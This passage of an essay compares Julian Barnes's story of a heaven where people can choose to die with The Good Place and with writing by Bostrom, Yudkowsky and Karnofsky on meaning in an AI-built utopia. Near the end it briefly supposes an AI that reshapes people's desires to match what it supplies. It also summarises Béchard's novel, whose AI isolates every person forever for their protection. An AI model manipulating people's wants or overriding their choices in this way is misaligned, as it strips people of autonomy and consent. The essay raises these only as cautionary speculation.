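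The friends consider wiping the residents' memories so that old pleasures would feel new. This is the show's nearest equivalent to the transfer, and they reject it because the Bad Place used the same method. Eleanor, one of the four, instead proposes a door that anyone who feels complete can walk through to stop existing. The residents cheer, and the party becomes lively before anyone has used the door. Hypatia decides to stay and relearn what she has forgotten.

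In Barnes's heaven people could always choose to die, but having that option doesn't improve life there. The narrator doesn't learn of it until he has been there for some years, so his experience allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Before he finds out, he worries about golf. Afterwards he has centuries of sport, wine and sex, and never suggests that being able to die has made them any better.

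Eleanor says the door should help because vacations are special when they end. But residents can still stay in paradise as long as they like, so they have as much time as before. Molinsky, in *Making The Good Places Better*, traces the door to the philosopher Todd May, who advised the show after its creator, Michael Schur, had read May's book *Death*. The close resemblance to Barnes's story isn't evidence that Schur had read that too. May believes that our lives have to be mortal to be worth living. That is an argument for having to die, and people can ignore the door for ever. The door does let them leave, though, and plenty of people enjoy a party more when they know they can go home. The relief would be greatest for people who had believed they could never leave, which may be why the option of dying does so little for Barnes's narrator, who had only just begun to worry.

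In the last episode, most of the friends leave contented. As The Good Place Wiki's *Chapter 52* recounts, Jason is the first to feel ready, after thousands of attempts at a perfect game of the football video game *Madden*. Barnes's narrator looked ahead to his perfect round of golf and thought, "and then what?", but Jason gets his perfect score and is at peace with there being nothing next. Chidi, a philosophy professor, felt ready long before he left, but stayed because Eleanor, who loved him, couldn't accept it. Barnes's narrator never has to consider how his leaving would affect his wife, since she isn't there.

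Critics disagree about what these departures mean. Robison-Greene (2020), in *The Good Place and the Good Life*, thinks the characters leave out of peaceful satisfaction and "not exactly" out of boredom. A gloomier essay for Santa Clara University concludes that even their love for one another can't sustain them for eternity. A theological critic in Church Life Journal calls the exit suicide and argues that the characters' restlessness is really a desire for God, who never appears in the show. Barnes's heaven does provide God for anyone who wants him, and the worshippers die off anyway, though a theologian could fairly reply that believers don't have in mind a God who exists on request.

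Schur's own view is as sweeping as Margaret's. In Primetimer's *Michael Schur explains The Good Place's penultimate episode*, he calls it an "inescapable truth that any version of eternity is bad". Pamela Hieronymi, another philosopher who advised the show, told Deseret News that she disagreed with its view that an infinite life without trouble would be meaningless.

The plot gives her some support. Tahani, the fourth friend, finishes the list of everything she wanted to learn and invites the others to a last get-together. Then she decides that going through the door would waste what she knows, and becomes an apprentice architect of afterlives, which is work that other people need. In Barnes's heaven the staff are the ones with work like that. Margaret is still seeing clients after several millennia, and Brigitta still looks in for a cup of hot chocolate, though Barnes doesn't say whether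 the staff can die off.

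## What the story shows about a utopia built by AI

The most advanced machine in *The Dream* is a shopping trolley that steers itself to avoid collisions. No writer on AI appears to have cited the story, and most people who have used it since 1989 were interested in immortality or religion. The Tablet's *Endless questions* (2016), a review of a radio series about the afterlife, says that the inhabitants of Barnes's heaven are "very soon bored to distraction". That overstates it, since even those who give up soonest last a few hundred years. The World Database of Happiness lists *The Dream* in its bibliography but leaves it out of its archive of findings because the story has "no new data on present happiness".

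In *Heaven as Dystopia* (2026), a blogger named Nigel independently raises the same worry, that AI will take over almost everyone's work and leave people with "lives of mindless luxury". He asks ChatGPT whether any past elite lived like that, and it suggests Roman senators under the emperors, the samurai of peacetime Japan and the French nobility before the Revolution. The comparison is loose, because a French duke still had rivals and could lose his position.

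A recent novel by Béchard comes much closer to Barnes's story. *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence* describes the thought experiment behind the novel. Everyone on Earth wakes up alone in a room, and an AI tells them it has separated them forever for their own protection. It then builds each person a reality from their desires. Béchard had been reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on how advanced AI might go wrong.

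### When nobody needs your help

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people build superintelligent AI safely and use it well, and asks what they would then live for. The answer depends on how much the AI can do.

In a post-scarcity world, material goods cost almost nothing and paid work disappears. According to Hammerton's academic review, also called *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom finds this problem "relatively superficial". People could develop a culture of leisure and live well on art, sport, nature, games and conversation.

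A post-instrumental world is harder to live in, because people don't need to make an effort even for their own purposes. Nobody has to exercise if tiny robots can condition the body overnight, and nobody has to study if an AI can write the knowledge into the brain. Exercise is already unnecessary in Barnes's heaven. When his narrator starts worrying about his health, he gets a rowing machine, lifts weights and cuts down to half a packet of currant biscuits a day, but Margaret tells him the worry is "quite unnecessary". He still has to learn golf, though, and takes centuries to get his score down to 18. A fully post-instrumental heaven could have given him that skill while he slept.

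The last addition is autopotency, the power to change one's own body and mind. Barnes's heaven is poor at providing this. It can alter a nose, but everyone who asked for the transfer came back unhappy.

Bostrom thinks autopotency would let people abolish boredom by changing how they feel. A boring life would still be boring, however much they enjoyed it, because he treats boringness as a quality of the life itself. His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City* who lives as software and can edit his own mind. Peer has made himself love carving table legs. He has 162,329 of them in a warehouse and can think of nothing better than making more.

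The narrator asks Margaret to turn him into someone roughly like Peer, and she never objects that such a life might be boring even if he loved it. That objection would be strange to put to Peer, who has no complaints, but it has more force for someone deciding whether to become like him, since that person still cares about things other than table legs.

The narrator has the reverse problem. His life includes ballooning, surgery, the jungle and several centuries of arguing about books, so it looks far more interesting from outside than Peer's, but he is the one looking for a way out. If boredom and boringness can each occur without the other, the story is mainly about boredom, which is easier for a future technology to cure than boringness.

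### Answers for people who object to cheating

In *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander sorts Bostrom's answers by how strict a reader is about cheating. The least strict could accept wireheading, which produces bliss directly in the brain. Bostrom asks readers not to dismiss it too quickly, because a good version would be nothing like a drug habit. It could combine the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at relativity, and the mixture could change within a day.

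Someone who thinks wireheading is cheating could spend the time on great art, with a mind improved enough to appreciate it. Bostrom is unsure whether possible art would run out over a billion years, but he suggests that people could change their standards a little each time and notice finer differences. They could also rely on humbler pleasures. He writes that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one from a century earlier.

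A stricter person may want some chance of failure, and she can have it by climbing Everest on foot. A machine could put her on the summit at once, but a helicopter can already do much the same for climbers, and they don't feel that this spoils the climb.

The answers become more contrived when people want to make a difference to somebody else. One person could promise to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, to give the friend a reason to climb it. Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky". For people who won't accept a purpose that someone has invented for them, the book's best suggestions are religious ritual and duties to the dead, because a robot can't fast for a believer or take the place of descendants whose grandmother wanted them to remember her.

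Alexander doubts that even sport and religion would survive. He imagines a computer that can predict exactly how much a person will lift after a year's training, from her genes and her exercise plan. The few people with the best genes would compete to follow the plan perfectly, and one would lose because she missed a session to attend a funeral. That would be about as dull to watch as Barnes's narrator playing another round of golf in 18 shots. Alexander also thinks going to church might feel like doing taxes if people became clever enough to work out which religion was true.

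The one idea Alexander likes without reservation is Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where utopia doesn't apply. If a climber falls into a crevasse there, no machine will rescue her, and she will really die. But Alexander immediately notes that she might change her mind at the bottom and shout for help. People could agree on a safe word beforehand, but then they would have to decide whether to allow zones without one. He observes that such questions would at least give them some politics.

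These zones would add the danger that New Heaven lacks. Nobody in New Heaven dies without wanting to, so nothing the narrator does on a mountain there can be brave.

Alexander's main complaint is that Bostrom wrote several pieces of fiction for the book and set none of them in utopia. Alexander isn't sure he could write such a story himself and make the lives in it look both happy and meaningful. Barnes had written something like it thirty-five years earlier, but he made the lives in it look happy without making them look meaningful.

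Bostrom gives two reasons for optimism about a utopia built by AI: pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning, and people might not lack much meaning in the first place. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which people can't do if machines have made all their efforts redundant. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has now, and asks why that isn't enough.

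Hammerton accepts that this gives one plausible theory on which life in utopia could be highly meaningful. But Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals, and he doesn't explain how much pleasure it takes to make up for a given loss of meaning. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether the narrator is wrong to want to give up so much pleasure. The book consists of fictional lectures, and the last one stops before Bostrom has finished. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a reviewer who called the ending "an abrupt oops, out of time".

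### Keeping things difficult

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, wants people in the future to still have hard things to do. In his Fun Theory blog posts from 2008 and 2009, he compares a life without effort to a video game you can win by pressing a button. He thinks a good future would replace dull and pointless work with better challenges rather than rest. He also wants novelty that teaches people something. Someone who had mastered everything within her reach could become more intelligent and take on harder problems. Yudkowsky would therefore not settle for the life of Peer, the character in Greg Egan's novel Permutation City who makes himself enjoy carving table legs.

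Yudkowsky also objects to letting machines take over everything important. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, superintelligent Minds run a very pleasant civilisation, but Yudkowsky complains that its humans are no longer the main characters. He would rather people built AI that left them something to do.

This addresses the problem earlier than Bostrom does, but it works only for some kinds of difficulty. An AI could reasonably leave chess or mountaineering to people, but it would generally be cruel to reserve for them the work that matters most to others. If it knew the cure for cancer, for example, it could hardly withhold it so that doctors would have something to live for.

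The idea that people in a perfect world might be glad to die is much older than Barnes's story. George Orwell, in a passage quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post *Eutopia is Scary*, writes that the rational horses of *Gulliver's Travels* live without quarrels, insecurity or passion, and "appear somewhat glad to die when their time comes".

### Whether utopia only sounds dull

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suspects that utopias seem unappealing partly because of how they are described. He argues that they tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, and homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of living in detail. They also sound alien, because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily name. He thinks a description of today's world would have horrified most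 people a thousand years ago, even though it is probably much better than theirs.

New Heaven does well at keeping things familiar. The narrator is reassured when he finds his old sports jacket in the cupboard, along with the trousers his wife threw out. Margaret admits that people's requests don't vary much, so New Heaven is fairly homogeneous, and it becomes dull only after a very long time.

In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky also reports a survey in which he asked several hundred people online to rate descriptions of utopia, some he had collected and some he had written. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. Single features scored higher. A world where nobody goes hungry, one without violent conflict, and one without discrimination by race or gender all averaged 4.5 or more. People agreed much more about what they wanted to get rid of than about what should replace it.

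The most popular full description was of a world where people may do anything that doesn't interfere with others and can afford whatever they want. This surprised Karnofsky, because most of his respondents were on the political left, yet the government-centred utopia he had written did very badly. The popular description would nearly fit New Heaven, but it also states that everyone feels fulfilled and has strong friendships. Barnes doubts that people could stay fulfilled in such a place.

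A more basic limit of the survey is that it measured only what people thought of a paragraph. Barnes's narrator would have given New Heaven the top rating on his first morning. If Karnofsky is right, a utopia that sounds unappealing might still be good to live in, and Barnes's story suggests that a wonderful-sounding one might become tiresome after three hundred years. Either possibility makes it hard to choose a utopia from its description.

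*Minimal Viable Paradise*, a LessWrong essay that treats the good future as a kind of Heaven, proposes a more demanding test. A life is really good if the person living it would strongly endorse it after enough time to reflect. This test is better than a survey, but the narrator's case shows that it is ambiguous. He has had several millennia to reflect and says that he enjoyed every minute, but he doesn't want many more of them.

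Karnofsky's favourite design lets people change their minds. Each citizen starts in a waiting room with four doors, which lead to worlds ranging from the present one without its obvious evils to a life of constant pleasure. People choose a door and how they will reconsider that choice, for instance by forgetting the waiting room and finding themselves back in it after ten years. Karnofsky wants them to live roughly 500 years, long enough to try every door about twice for 60 to 70 years each time. Some people in New Heaven are ready to die by then.

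### How far the comparison holds

The argument from finite possibilities works only if life is eternal, since someone with a very long but finite life may never run out of new kinds of experience. A person who needs a new kind every month would go through 12,000 in a thousand years and 12 million in a million years. Nobody knows how many kinds there are, so nobody can say whether either life would be too long.

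This helps less than it might, because the first people to leave New Heaven do so long before they have spent anything like an eternity there. If they are typical, an AI that only extended human life to a thousand years could cause the same problem. But the only evidence that people would choose to die so soon is the numbers Barnes picked for his story.

The next difference, which is more favourable to an AI utopia, is that the narrator lives in an almost private world. Early on he asks Brigitta what will happen when his wife arrives, and whether she will mind about the woman who visits him at night. Brigitta answers, "Will she know?" If heaven can keep both husband and wife happy in this way, almost nothing either of them does can matter to the other. An AI could also give people private worlds, as Béchard's does, but abundance doesn't require it. People in a shared world would still have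 marriages, children, feuds and neighbours.

Sharing a world wouldn't be enough if everybody in it could get whatever they needed from a machine. They would also have to want some things from one person in particular. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, a review of Bostrom's book, mentions his suggestion that a friend might give someone the "gift of purpose" by requiring them to do something. Families do this all the time, though Alexander's example of the sad friend makes it sound silly. A girl playing in a school football match wants her father to watch, and a more attentive spectator would be no substitute. If the narrator had had somebody like that in heaven, Margaret's advice about golf might have mattered less to him.

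The story is least useful as a guide to people who can change themselves. Arena Magazine argues that people with our biology and desires would not stay that way in a solved world, because they would want to change. Almost nobody in New Heaven does. An AI that could alter minds well would remove the narrator's difficulty, but people would still have to decide whether to become like Peer.

They might also find it hard to tell whose idea the change was. When people in New Heaven ask for an operation, the staff suggest that they really want something else, and Margaret says, "Normally they agree with us." In the story this is only tactful customer service. But an AI that could adjust people's desires directly could satisfy everyone by making them want whatever it already supplied, and they would sincerely say they were happy.

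The most important difference between Barnes's heaven and a utopia built by AI may be how people can leave. Barnes's narrator can always stop, which is why his story is a comedy. But he can leave only by dying, because there is nowhere else to go and even Hell is a theme park. A society with AI could offer other ways out. Alexander wonders whether the inhabitants of utopia might have their own Amish, with farms where people go hungry if the corn doesn't grow, and Karnofsky's citizens can go back to the waiting room. Someone tired of perfect golf could spend fifty years playing on a worse course before deciding whether to die.

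An AI could also build something much worse than Barnes's heaven. Harvard Review's *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine*, a review of Béchard's novel, explains that his AI was ordered to protect human beings and never harm them, so it isolates them, fulfils their every desire and prolongs their lives indefinitely. A man there who had finished with golf, like Barnes's narrator, would have no one like Margaret to tell him that he could leave.
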